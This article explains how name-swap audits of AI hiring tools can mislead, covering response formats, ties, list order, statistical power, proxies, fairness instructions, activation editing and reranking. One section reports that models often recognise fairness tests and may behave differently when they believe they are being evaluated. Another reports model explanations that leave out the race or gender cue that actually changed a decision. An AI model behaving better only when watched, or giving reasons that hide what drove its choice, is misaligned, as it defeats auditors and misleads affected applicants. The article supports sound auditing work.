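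Such conflicts arise partly because a yes-or-no answer changes only when an applicant crosses the model's own threshold. Suppose a model scores women slightly higher than men but rejects only hopeless applicants. A scoring test would detect the preference, while a yes-or-no test might not. The studies also differed in language, résumés and job detail, so the form of the answer may not fully explain the conflicts.

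The wording of a job advertisement can also affect the result, and Gao's prompts did not include an advertisement. Kitahara and Yamaguchi found that small models recommended non-White candidates less strongly for advertisements with phrases like "seamless cultural fit" than for those that stressed equal opportunity. Their prompts stated each candidate's race, so the size of the effect may be different when only a name suggests it.

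### Black men and Black women

Comparing all Black applicants with all White applicants can hide opposite effects for women and men. In An's test, Black women scored about 0.16 points above White women, while Black men scored 0.30 below White men. Averaging the two gives a gap of only 0.07 points against Black applicants, which is barely detectable even with 361,000 résumés.

By 2025 An's team had tested five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* reports that the leading models favoured women and disadvantaged Black men. Gao's team included related models in its test and found no significant preference for White names in models after GPT-3.5, but the two results don't necessarily conflict. Gao's team created profiles for Black and White men and women but published only the overall racial gap. A model that favoured Black women and marked down Black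 men could appear neutral in their table, or even appear to favour Black applicants. Publishing the four pass rates for each model would settle whether the results conflict, without querying the models again.

Wilson and Caliskan's embedding models produced a starker result for Black men, who lost to White men in all 27 tests. But the White names used in this comparison were 5.5 times as common as the Black names. The researchers tested equally common names for the overall race and gender comparisons, but not for Black and White men separately, so the rarity of the Black names could account for part of the disadvantage.

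Wilson and Caliskan say that the models reproduce a real pattern of discrimination against Black men. Field experiments give this mixed support. Bertrand and Mullainathan found similar racial gaps for men and women overall and a larger gap for men in sales jobs, but the sales comparison rests on few callbacks. In the much larger experiment by Kline and colleagues, the penalty for a Black name was 1.4 points greater for women than for men, so a model that copied those employers wouldn't single out Black men.

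### Why newer models might favour women and Black applicants

Gao and colleagues think developers caused the reversal when they tuned their models to avoid prejudice. They point out that OpenAI's models first favoured White names, then Black names, and then showed no significant gap. But they tested only one model from each stage, and the models differ in much more than their tuning.

They also argue that models with a stronger preference for Black names tend to have a stronger preference for women, as would happen if one procedure had produced both. The figures in their table don't support this. Across the thirteen models with both results, the correlation is about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Without GPT-3.5, it is −0.07. Claude 3 Haiku had by far the strongest preference for women and no significant racial gap, while Llama-3.1-8B had the strongest preference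 for Black names and only a modest one for women.

The Japanese results fit the tuning explanation somewhat better. The preference for women was largest in three commercial models from American companies and smaller in DeepSeek and Llama, and it persisted in a country where men dominate management. But Hoffstedde and colleagues say their design can't identify the cause. None of these studies compared the same model before and after tuning.

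Gao and colleagues suggest that model size may also affect the gap. Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names by 3.01 points, while the much larger Llama-3.3-70B showed no significant gap. But the two models come from different releases, so size isn't the only difference between them.

An and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 was responding to the politics of the applicant's state. The model favoured women more strongly in California and New York than in Florida, Georgia and Texas, where it penalised Black men more. If it associates some states with support for diversity, that could influence its scores. But five states are too few to separate politics from other differences between them, and An's team calls the evidence suggestive.

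Name frequency is the only explanation that anyone has tested by changing the supposed cause, and that test covered embedding models. Frequency alone can't account for the differences between Gao's models, since all of them were given names from the same lists, but it could contribute if their training texts differed. The lists also come partly from one of the best-known experiments on discrimination, and a newer model's training text could include many discussions of it. The model might then give the unprejudiced answer because the names resemble a test. Gao and colleagues didn't try less familiar names.

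Finally, the name effects may come from different applicants in each model. GPT-3.5 advanced 91 percent of the profiles, so a name could change the outcome only for candidates it rated as weak. Claude 3 Haiku advanced 25 percent, so a name could change the outcome only for fairly strong ones. If name effects depend on how good the candidate looks, as Bertrand and Mullainathan found with employers, part of the apparent reversal could come from the different pass rates. Researchers could check this by asking each model for scores and setting its cut-off so that every model advances the same share.

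They could also run Gao's pairs through several other models from 2023, some of which can still be downloaded, including the original Mistral-7B. This would show whether favouring White men was typical of that year's models or specific to one of them.

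## When can the result of a name-swap test be trusted?

A name-swap test can be trusted if it could have detected a gap big enough to matter and if it ran the software the way an employer runs it. Many tests fail one of these conditions. The order of the candidates, a ban on ties or a yes-or-no question can create a gap or hide one, and a model may detect that the request is a test. One careful recent test found that names had hardly any effect in five current models. But its prompts gave little detail, and another study found gaps of up to 12 percentage points when its prompts described the employer.

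### A reversal that didn't carry over to hiring

Name-swap tests may contradict each other because they present the question to the model in different forms. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) had 14 models judge invented appeals for money towards rent, medical bills or education. When the models rated one appeal at a time from 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White ones, and Asian claimants scored 0.05 higher. When the same models ranked appeals side by side, Asian claimants placed 0.067 ranks below White ones, and Black claimants were about level with White ones.

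Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They took 12 invented profiles for each field from *AgentFairBench* and put 40 full names on each, five for every combination of gender and four groups (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian). They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and two Chinese models with downloadable weights, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3. Each model rated every application from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected it, and ranked sets of four with ties allowed. In the sets that measured racial bias, the four profiles differed in quality, and each race appeared equally often at every level of quality and in every position. This let the study detect an effect of race over many sets without any single set looking like a test of race. The whole study took 40,726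 requests.

Before collecting any data, Vohra and Ravikiran chose as their main question whether Black job applicants fared differently in ratings than in rankings. The difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from −0.15 to 0.17. They had also planned 36 comparisons, covering Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants in three fields and three formats. None was significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

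The main question doesn't match Lukk's result very well, because it was Asian claimants who went from ahead to behind. For Asian job applicants, the difference between formats was −0.02 standard deviations, but the interval was −0.29 to 0.24, so a sizeable reversal is still possible.

The data showed some sign of an effect, even though none of the 36 comparisons counted as significant. Black names got slightly higher ratings in both hiring and lending, and either difference would have passed an ordinary significance test. The lending gap has a p-value between 0.002 and 0.003, but with 36 comparisons, the strongest result needs a p-value below about 0.0014 to count by itself.

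### How small a gap could the test detect?

A finding of no difference is informative only if the test would have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by adding artificial disparities of known size to the triage rankings and running their analysis on the result. It estimated a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It estimated a disparity of 0.10 as 0.08, but the interval included zero, so the method can't reliably detect disparities as small as the one Lukk reported. The check also covers only the statistics, not whether the models associated the names with the intended groups.

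Vohra and Ravikiran's better evidence comes from equivalence tests. An ordinary test checks whether the data rule out a gap of zero, while an equivalence test checks whether they rule out any gap large enough to matter. The equivalence test succeeds if the whole 90 percent interval for the gap lies inside the chosen margin. Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins from Lukk's results, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 places for rankings.

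The original hiring rankings were too imprecise to pass. After seeing that result, the researchers collected four times as many additional rankings, and they say openly that they did so. The combined gap was 0.008 places with a standard error of 0.027, so the far end of the 90 percent interval is:

0.008 + 1.64 × 0.027 ≈ 0.052 places

That is inside the margin of 0.067. Hiring ratings also passed, with a far end of 0.084 points against a margin of 0.090.

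The table shows the gaps between Black and White names. A positive number means the result favoured Black names. The last column shows the gap that each comparison had an 80 percent chance of detecting.

| Comparison | Gap | 95% interval | Detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, rating (points) | +0.047 | 0.002 to 0.092 | 0.064 |
| Lending, rating (points) | +0.045 | 0.016 to 0.074 | 0.042 |
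| Triage, rating (points) | +0.003 | −0.015 to 0.021 | 0.026 |
| Hiring, yes or no (percentage points) | −0.2 | −0.5 to 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Hiring, ranking (places), original data | +0.03 | −0.15 to 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Hiring, ranking (places), all data | +0.008 | −0.044 to 0.060 | 0.074 |

In hiring, Black names could therefore gain up to 0.084 rating points, or about one extra point for every 12 applicants. The smallest detectable gaps in ranking were 0.13 places in lending and 0.23 in triage, so a penalty the size of Lukk's 0.067 could exist in either field without being detected. A loss of 0.23 places would put a patient one place lower in almost one ranking out of four.

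These figures are also averages over five models. Gao and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-397B, one of the five, advanced Black names 1.04 percentage points more often than White ones. A gap of that size in a single model moves the average by only about 0.2 points, which is too small for the pooled yes-or-no result to firmly rule out.

Vohra and Ravikiran also describe a mistake of their own. When they reworded the instructions in a side experiment on a subsample, the models appeared to penalise Black names by 0.32 points. But their schedule had put Black names on weaker applications in that subsample. Under the original wording, those applications averaged 2.96, compared with 3.39 for the applications with White names. When they compared the same applications under both wordings, the effect of the new wording on the racial gap shrank to −0.01. Name-swapping is supposed to prevent differences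 in application quality from being mistaken for bias, but using a subsample can reintroduce them.

### Order and ties

In the disguised rankings, candidates listed first gained 0.11 places. This effect was 0.094 standard deviations, about twice the largest demographic effect on the same rankings (0.049). But the interval for the difference between the two effects includes zero, so the study's title slightly overstates the result.

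The effect of résumé order can easily look like bias. Suppose a model choosing between two résumés that are identical except for the names picks the first one 80 percent of the time, regardless of the names. If the testers happen to list the White name first in 60 percent of pairs, the model picks the White name in 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 56 percent, of pairs and the Black name in 44 percent. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, which fails the four-fifths rule.

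By contrast, all four models that Roy and colleagues tested picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked it less than half the time when it came first, though they could also call a tie, so the weaker résumé didn't necessarily win the rest. In lists of four, the strongest résumé did best when it came last. Since some models favour the top of a list and others the bottom, testers can't correct for order with a standard adjustment and have to show the candidates in every order.

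Banning ties can distort the result even more. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested nine open-weight models on résumés for professional jobs in Sydney, signalling ethnic background through a paragraph about community work and interests rather than a name. When the models had to pick a winner, the selection-rate ratio relative to Anglo candidates was 0.39, equivalent to losing 72 of 100 contests. When they could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so in at least 94 percent of pairs, and the disparity disappeared.

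Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 figure spurious. When the models had to choose between candidates, they overwhelmingly picked the first one, and they also favored fuller résumés. Résumés with a neutral paragraph beat those with no such paragraph in 64.8 percent of comparisons, while résumés with an ethnically marked paragraph did so in 58.8 to 63.4 percent. When the models scored each résumé separately, any effect shared by the minority groups was less than 0.13 points out of 100.

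"Spurious" may be too strong. A preference for whichever résumé is listed first cancels out when each pair appears in both orders, as it did in the comparisons between résumés with and without the paragraph. If the Anglo pairs also appeared in both orders, a ratio of 0.39 requires some consistent preference between the texts, however slight. A forced choice turns a slight preference into a win or a loss. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that many real systems can't return a tie either. The 0.39 then describes how such a system might separate two otherwise equal candidates, not how it would treat an ordinary applicant pool, where most candidates differ in something that matters.

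Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties throughout, so their results don't cover software that must produce a strict order. Allowing ties also doesn't guarantee that a model will report them. Castleman and colleagues paired equally qualified résumés that they had reworded, and their models often picked a winner even when allowed to abstain, probably because the rewording gave them a basis for choosing. In software engineering, some of the models favoured Black candidates and women.

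### When yes or no is too blunt

Roy and colleagues built 210 résumés for 14 jobs. They started with one that met every requirement, then removed required qualifications or added desirable ones. They prompted each model to assess the résumés in several formats, including a yes-or-no decision, a grade from 1 to 5 and a score from 0 to 100, and repeated each request 20 times. The table shows the share of jobs in which a model gave the résumé a less favorable result after they removed three required qualifications.

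| Model | Yes or no | 1 to 5 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 36% | 71% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 14% | 71% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 79% | 93% | 100% |

In 12 of the 14 jobs, Nemotron shortlisted the weakened résumé as often as the original. A name-swap test that compared only yes-or-no decisions from such a model would find nothing, but that would not be evidence that the model is unbiased. MiniMax cut its average score for a backend engineer from 72.0 to 59.5 when the three qualifications were removed, but still shortlisted the candidate every time.

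Scores pick up more differences than yes-or-no decisions do, but the same score doesn't mean the same thing in every model. The cut-off that best reproduced a model's own yes-or-no decisions ranged from 53 for MiniMax to 73 for DeepSeek and GPT-OSS. A two-point gap between names may therefore change many decisions or none, depending on where the employer sets the cut-off.

Individual scores can also differ between names when the averages don't. Roy's team found no significant average effect of surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes. But after some qualifications were removed from an orthopaedic surgeon's résumé, DeepSeek gave "Rahul Damor" 30 and "Rahul Tiwari" 70. Both had scored 72 before the change. GPT-OSS gave "Pooja Nadar" 55 and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78 for the same computing job. The disadvantaged surname scored lower in both of these cases, but in another it scored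 23 points higher.

The researchers picked these pairs after the fact from thousands of scores because they were extreme. Without repeat scores under the same name, such a pair can't show whether the gap came from the surname or from random variation in the model's scores. Either way, acceptable average results don't help an applicant who scores 30 instead of 70.

### Do models behave better when they spot a test?

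Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had received earlier and asked what the request was for. Some requests contained four copies of one application, each under a name associated with a different race. The models identified these as fairness tests every time when choosing from a list of purposes, and 89 percent of the time when answering in their own words.

The list itself prompted some of the "fairness" answers. When choosing from it, the models also picked "fairness" for 74 percent of the sets whose names all came from the same group. When answering in their own words, they described only 5 percent of those sets as fairness tests, 2 percent of the disguised racial comparisons, and none of the single applications. Most name-swap tests, including Gao's, show one application per request, so models are probably less likely to identify them as fairness tests than they are to identify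 side-by-side tests of identical résumés.

Whether a model recognizes the test matters only if this changes its answers, and Lukk suspects that it does. When the 14 models he tested divided $10,000 among appeals that differed only in the claimants' names, nearly all of them split the money equally. When the stories differed too, the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. Some of that increase may be noise, because Lukk averaged absolute differences, which grow whenever the amounts vary more, regardless of which group receives more.

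Vohra and Ravikiran also gave the models four copies of an application that differed only in a detail such as a hobby, and the models tied all of those too. So the models may have tied the name-swapped applications simply because they were equal, with no hidden preference. But the models took the hobby sets for fairness tests as often as the name-swapped sets, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

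Models can recognise tests in settings other than hiring. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts of evaluations and of ordinary use. Shown one of each, a model would rank the evaluation as more test-like 76 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But the models were asked to spot the tests, so this doesn't show that they would notice one unprompted and act on it.

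*Value Leakage* (2026) comes closer to showing an effect on behaviour. When the researchers told models that a prompt belonged to an evaluation, the models' own values biased their answers much less. That experiment wasn't about hiring, and the added sentence may have worked as a request for good behaviour. The drop in bias also suggests that the models hadn't already assumed they were being tested, because if they had, the sentence would have changed nothing.

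### What else does a name say?

A name also hints at education, income and citizenship, as Keita and colleagues note, and Vohra and Ravikiran add that some names seem more foreign than others. If the Black names in a test suggest poorer families than the White names do, the test measures a mixture of race and class. The title "Mrs." likewise signals marriage as well as gender, and Keita's team found that it affected salary estimates in GPT-3.5, one of the five models they tested.

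Conversely, a model may not connect the name with race at all. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, studied models' advice on health, pay and the law, signalling the user's race by a first name, dialect, earlier conversations or an outright statement. When they asked GPT-5.2 to guess the race of users with Black names, it answered "Black" in only 9 to 36 percent of cases, depending on the list of names. Llama 3.1 8B did so in 5 to 11 percent.

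The result often depended on which signal of race was used. In eight of nine combinations of model and task, at least two signals gave significantly opposite results about which race the model favoured. Results from names rarely went against the majority of signals, but they also showed racial gaps close to zero, so a test that uses only names could miss a bias that dialect would reveal.

Researchers can at least check that a result doesn't depend on any single name. When Vohra and Ravikiran left out each name in turn, no main comparison changed by more than 0.02. *AgentFairBench* uses its own set of 30 names and states that it can only partly show that they signal the intended demographic groups.

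### Invented résumés and bare models

Invented résumés let a tester keep everything the same except the name. Castleman and colleagues also prefer them because a model may have seen public résumés during training. But language models usually write the invented résumés, and models may score text in their own style higher. Castleman and colleagues therefore used two models from different companies to write theirs. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, recommend using models from different families to write and score the résumés.

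Invented candidates also tend to be too clearly qualified or unqualified. With only 12 profiles per field, Vohra and Ravikiran may have had few borderline candidates, whose results a name is most likely to change. In Chen and Xiao's test, most models shortlisted everybody. Experts can also dispute the intended order of quality. When Roy's team asked experts to compare pairs of its résumés, about 80 percent of 186 judgments agreed with that order.

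Real résumés have more gaps, oddities and borderline cases than made-up ones, so testing with them comes closer to an employer's applicant pool. But a swapped name can clash with the rest of the résumé, for example when a man's name appears above a degree from a women's college. Résumés that seem real also may not be. The 2,484 résumés in Keita's study came from a résumé-building site, and the researchers treat them as realistic stand-ins.

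A vendor's product contains more than a language model, and its other parts can shrink or widen a name gap. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) describes a commercial system whose parser masks personal details before the résumé reaches the scoring model, so a name gap in the bare model might never appear in that product's output. Other products add a job posting, a company description and a cut-off, any of which might create a gap. Castleman's team suspects that many government agencies and smaller companies use general models without adapting them. A test of the bare model is more accurate for employers that do this.

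Yashwant and colleagues, who mostly work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, tested a chain of software that structures résumés, converts them into embeddings and ranks them. They varied cues such as gender, age and disability for 100 invented candidates. Scores and places in the top group stayed within the test's limits, but measures of rank stability and ranking quality gave borderline warnings. One of those warnings was for the neutral version, which carried no demographic cue.

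### Is a finding of no difference reassuring?

There is a reasonable case for trusting name-swap tests that find little or no bias in recent models. Vohra and Ravikiran tested five current models from five companies in three formats and could rule out hiring gaps as large as those that had prompted the study. Three of Roy's four models showed no significant difference between any groups of names. In Gao's larger test, no model released after 2023 significantly favoured White names or men. These studies used different résumés, names and prompts, so one shared flaw is unlikely to explain all their results. If the models were strongly biased against Black or female applicants, at least one of these tests should have detected it.

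The main evidence against trusting the result comes from *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025). The researchers gave models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash real IT résumés and asked whether to interview each candidate. With simple prompts, the models showed almost no bias. But when the researchers added an employer's name, its location and text from its careers page, or told the models to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The models' explanations of their decisions showed no sign of this bias.

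Vohra and Ravikiran's prompts didn't describe the company or limit how many applicants the models could accept. They also switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could. When they turned it on for two models, the rating advantage for Black names fell from 0.075 points to 0.009, so switching it off doesn't seem to have hidden a larger gap. They didn't test the effect of adding company details.

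Karvonen and Marks have the stronger argument about products. Adding a careers page to the prompt is a small change, and almost any employer's prompt will contain something like it. Their models are older, so nobody knows whether the five newer ones would react the same way, but a null result from a bare prompt can't show whether they would. Such a result is fair evidence that a model has no large, general bias against a group's names. It is little evidence of the size or even the direction of the gap in a particular employer's system, since the gaps Karvonen and Marks found ran against White candidates and men.

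### A test protocol

An employer or auditor who wants a result worth relying on could proceed as follows.

1. Run the whole product with the employer's own postings, instructions and cut-off. Karvonen and Marks's gaps appeared only with such details, and a parser that masks names can remove a gap that the bare model shows.
2. Before starting, choose the main comparison and the smallest gap that would matter, then collect enough data to rule it out. Vohra and Ravikiran's first hiring rankings were too few. If a new name changes the decision in 6 percent of pairs, as it did for GPT-3.5, a test needs about 5,000 pairs for a four-in-five chance of ruling out a one-point gap that doesn't exist, and about 20,000 for half a point.
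3. Include plenty of borderline candidates, and confirm that the software reacts when a required qualification disappears. Nemotron's yes-or-no answers mostly failed this check.
4. Put each group's names on every application equally often, in every subsample too. Otherwise weaker applications can pass for a racial penalty, as they did in Vohra and Ravikiran's rewording experiment.
5. Use many names for each group, matched for social class and for how common they are, and add another signal of race or gender. Tonneau's models often failed to connect a name with a race.
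6. Repeat each request under the same name. Without repeats, nobody can tell whether a surname or chance separated the 30 from the 70.
7. Show the candidates in every order, and allow ties only if the product does. Order changed the winner in Roy's test, and a ban on ties produced Chen and Xiao's 0.39.
8. In side-by-side tests, mix candidates of different quality so that the comparison isn't obvious, and run a version in which all the names come from one group. The models recognised every undisguised comparison, and Yashwant's neutral version shows that a test can raise an alarm over nothing.
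9. Add a penalty of the size chosen in step 2 to one group's results and check that the analysis finds it. Vohra and Ravikiran's analysis couldn't reliably find the small disparities at issue.
10. Report every model, job and group separately, with its interval, and declare a gap absent only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. An average over five models can hide a one-point gap in one of them, and a result for Black applicants doesn't settle the question for Asian ones.

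## Do hidden names, fairness instructions or human reviewers solve the problem?

An employer whose audit finds a gap can hide applicants' names, tell the model to be fair, adjust the ranking, or have a person make the final choice. Each has failed in a test or fixed only part of the problem. The best results came from an experiment that changed the model's internal calculations, which an employer can't do with a commercial model it uses over the internet.

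### Résumés without names

Hiding names works if the name is the only thing that differs. Hoffstedde and colleagues used a filter to replace each name in their Japanese résumés with a placeholder. This removed 0.135 points of women's 0.139-point advantage on the 10-point scale. That was almost inevitable, because without the names the man's and the woman's applications were identical. The result covers four models. The fifth, GPT-4o, refused to evaluate 42 percent of the filtered applications, apparently because the placeholder triggered its safety filter.

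Other details on a résumé can also act as proxies for gender or race, as the women's colleges did at Amazon. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a résumé without a name still reveals about an applicant's gender and ethnicity. The researchers wrote 100 résumés for jobs advertised in Singapore and made 40 versions of each by adding languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies. These details suggested that the applicant was a man or a woman, and Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian. For example, volunteering at a mosque suggested a Malay applicant, and building computers suggested a man.

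The researchers then asked models to identify each applicant's ethnicity and gender. They scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of a group's members the model finds with how often it is right when it names that group. Out of a maximum of 1, the models scored between 0.925 and 0.997 for ethnicity and between 0.911 and 0.980 for gender. Human volunteers did about as well, so these clues weren't especially subtle.

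Gemini 3 Flash could infer ethnicity from candidates' languages alone, scoring about 0.97, but it scored only 0.47 for gender, the same as with no clues. Its gender score rose to 0.77 with activities, 0.86 with volunteering as well, and 0.98 with hobbies.

Tan's team didn't test whether an employer could hide ethnicity by deleting only the language line, because it always removed the other clues first. Chen and Xiao filled that gap with 620 Sydney résumés that all listed English and no other language. The clues in the paragraph about community work came in three strengths. The models could choose one of five backgrounds (Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese) or answer that they couldn't tell.

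The models chose the intended background 75.7 percent of the time overall and every time when the clues were explicit. With the faintest clues, the rate ranged from 8.6 percent for one model to 69.0 percent for another. Random guessing among five groups would be right 20 percent of the time, so the weakest model got little or nothing from the faint clues. The overall figure depends on the mix of strong and faint clues the researchers chose, and doesn't estimate how often a model could identify a real applicant's background.

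A simple program can delete a language field from an application, but it can't easily find every phrase in ordinary prose that reveals the applicant's gender or race. Deleting the whole paragraph that contains such a phrase is safer, but it also removes evidence that the applicant ran a youth club or managed a budget.

### Inferring a background and acting on it

A model that can infer an applicant's ethnicity doesn't necessarily treat the applicant differently. Chen and Xiao's models could usually identify the group, but any shared effect on minority candidates' scores was tiny.

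Tan and colleagues found clearer differences in 18 models. They compared each résumé with a version that lacked the added clues, and allowed ties. Averaged over the models, the most successful group's win rate was 6.5 percentage points higher than the least successful group's. When the models scored résumés separately, the groups' chances of getting the top score for a job differed by 6.3 points. Chinese men did best most often, and Malay and Indian applicants tended to do worst.

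Chance alone would produce some gap between the best and worst of eight groups, but the models also agreed on the order of the groups more than chance would explain. However, they all read the same five sets of clues for each group. If a robotics club makes a better impression than baking, every model would tend to favour the men who listed it. Tan's team responds that in four models the Chinese version won most often even when only the stated language differed. None of the advertisements asked for a particular language, though Mandarin could be useful in many Singapore jobs.

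The two studies differ in ways that could explain their results. Chen and Xiao kept languages constant, and all their applicants met every mandatory requirement. Tan's résumés had small weaknesses, so an extra detail could raise a score.

Karvonen and Marks found that a college affiliation can change models' decisions even when résumés have no names. They added an alumni network from either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, or Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly White. When the prompt described Meta as the employer, models favoured candidates from the Black colleges. The colleges differ in prestige as well as racial makeup, but the gap shrank when the researchers edited the models' internal representation of race, which suggests that race was at least part of the reason.

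### Telling the model to be fair

Karvonen and Marks found gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black candidates and women, even though every prompt told the model not to discriminate. They tried four instructions, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. When they added Meta's name, location and careers-page text to the prompts, the racial gap rose from 2 points to 11 in Mistral Small 24B and reached 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

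Asking these three commercial models to reason before deciding removed the gap. It returned when the researchers also told the models to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. For that test, they replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which had rejected nearly everyone, with an older Claude model. Meta's careers page praises diversity, so they deleted those phrases, but the gap stayed about the same size.

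These results show that an instruction doesn't reliably prevent a gap. They don't show whether it narrows or widens the gap, because the main comparisons all included an instruction. Hoffstedde's team tested the models with and without an instruction to disregard the candidate's name and gender and not to infer gender from the name. With the instruction, women's advantage fell by 0.023 points from 0.162, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The 95 percent interval includes reductions of up to 0.068 points, or about two fifths of the gap, and a different wording might reduce the gap more.

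Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested two other remedies. They cast models as hiring managers and asked whether to hire a candidate, how qualified the candidate was and what to pay. Some prompts included a statement that the company valued diversity, equity and inclusion, some asked for a reason, and some did both. Without these additions, the models generally favored women in hiring, but most offered women less pay. Neither addition consistently reduced these differences.

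The diversity statement seems to have made GPT-3.5 more biased. With men's and women's names, the p-value for the difference in hiring fell from 0.012 to less than 10⁻¹⁸. The number of requests was about the same, so the gap probably grew. Asking for a reason also cut the models' hiring rate by 15 to 40 percent, depending on the prompt and how it signalled gender.

The study has two weaknesses. It bases its measure of bias on one minus the p-value, which depends on the number of requests as well as the size of the gap, so with enough requests a tiny difference can score nearly as high as a huge one. The models are also old, since the study comes from a 2024 thesis that tested systems such as GPT-4, Llama 2 and Gemini 1.0.

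Asking for reasons doesn't reliably reduce bias in newer models either. In Tan's study, asking for two or three sentences of explanation raised the average gap between groups from 6.5 to 7.2 points in direct comparisons and from 6.3 to 7.2 in scoring, though some models improved. Giving the model a better-trained persona is also unreliable. When Keita and colleagues replaced an ordinary recruiter persona with a senior expert who had fairness training, the pay gap between men and women grew in some models and shrank in others.

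Instructions can also make unequal treatment harder to see. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) tested four models on mortgage applications and found that anti-bias instructions sometimes widened the gaps they were supposed to close. Under one instruction, Qwen2.5-7B gave applicants from minority neighbourhoods fewer specific reasons for refusal and more often chose "Other", which gives an applicant no information about what to fix. An auditor may not learn much from a model's explanations. Karvonen and Marks found 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic signal changed, and its reasoning did not mention race or gender for any of them.

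### Editing the model's calculations

A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called an activation, and recalculates that list at every layer. Instead of asking the model to ignore race and gender, Karvonen and Marks changed the part of the activation that carries them. Their method has four steps, which they carried out separately for each layer:

1. Run texts about White people and about Black people through the model, and average the activations for each set. Call the averages r₁ and r₂. Do the same for men and women.
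2. Subtract one average from the other, and divide each entry by its usual spread (its standard deviation), so that naturally variable entries don't dominate. Scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, u, along which the two groups differ.
3. Find how far each average lies along u, and take the midpoint: b = ½(r₁·u + r₂·u). The dot means multiplying corresponding entries and adding the results.
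4. While the model reads an application, move every activation v to that midpoint: v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, with an average of (5, 3) for White people and (5, 1) for Black people, and that both numbers had the same spread. The direction separating the groups is then (0, 1), and the midpoint along it is 2. If a résumé's activation is (6, 2.7) under a White name and (6, 1.2) under a Black name, the edit changes both to (6, 2). The first number, which might represent experience, stays the same. In a real model, the direction involves thousands of numbers, so the edit can also disturb other information.

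The researchers learned the directions from invented scenarios, then tested the edit on real résumés in four models with downloadable weights. Racial and gender gaps usually fell below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5, including in the prompts where instructions had failed. The edit also reduced the effect of the Black colleges, although the race direction came from other kinds of text. Where there had been no gap, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 percent.

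The edit lowered Mistral Small's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 0.1 points and Gemma-3 12B's by 3.7. An earlier version set the activation along the direction to zero instead of moving it to the midpoint, and left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

An employer needs access to the model's internals to do this, which rules out commercial models such as GPT and Claude unless their developers provide that access. The experiment covered only Black and White candidates and only men and women. The edit also wouldn't correct a gap that comes from real differences in the résumés, such as when candidates have fewer years of experience because earlier employers discriminated against them.

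### Reordering the list

In 2018, LinkedIn tested a change to its recruiter search that alters the order in which recruiters see people without changing their scores. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes the method. The system finds everyone who matches a recruiter's search and calculates each gender's share of them. If a gender's share is p, the first k places should include at least p × k people of that gender, rounded down, and at most p × k, rounded up.

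The algorithm fills the places one at a time. If a gender is about to fall below its minimum, its highest-scoring remaining candidate gets the place. Otherwise the place goes to the highest-scoring remaining candidate whose gender hasn't reached its maximum.

Suppose six men score 95, 93, 92, 90, 88 and 85, and four women score 89, 84, 80 and 78. Women are 40 percent of the pool.

| Place | Minimum women so far | Minimum men so far | Best remaining woman | Best remaining man | Chosen |
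|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 89 | 95 | Man, 95 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 89 | 93 | Man, 93 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 89 | 92 | Woman, 89 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 84 | 92 | Man, 92 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 84 | 90 | Woman, 84 |

The algorithm puts two women in the top five instead of the one that sorting by score would have put there, and the man who scored 90 drops from fourth place to sixth.

LinkedIn tested this for three weeks on half of its recruiter customers, with hundreds of thousands of users. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33 to 95 percent, though a later review of audits gives the starting figure as 50 percent. In the first 100 places, the less well represented gender went from roughly 23 percent below its share to 1 percent below (the average skew went from −0.259 to −0.011). The numbers of messages that recruiters sent and that candidates accepted didn't change detectably, so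 LinkedIn gave the new ranking to everyone.

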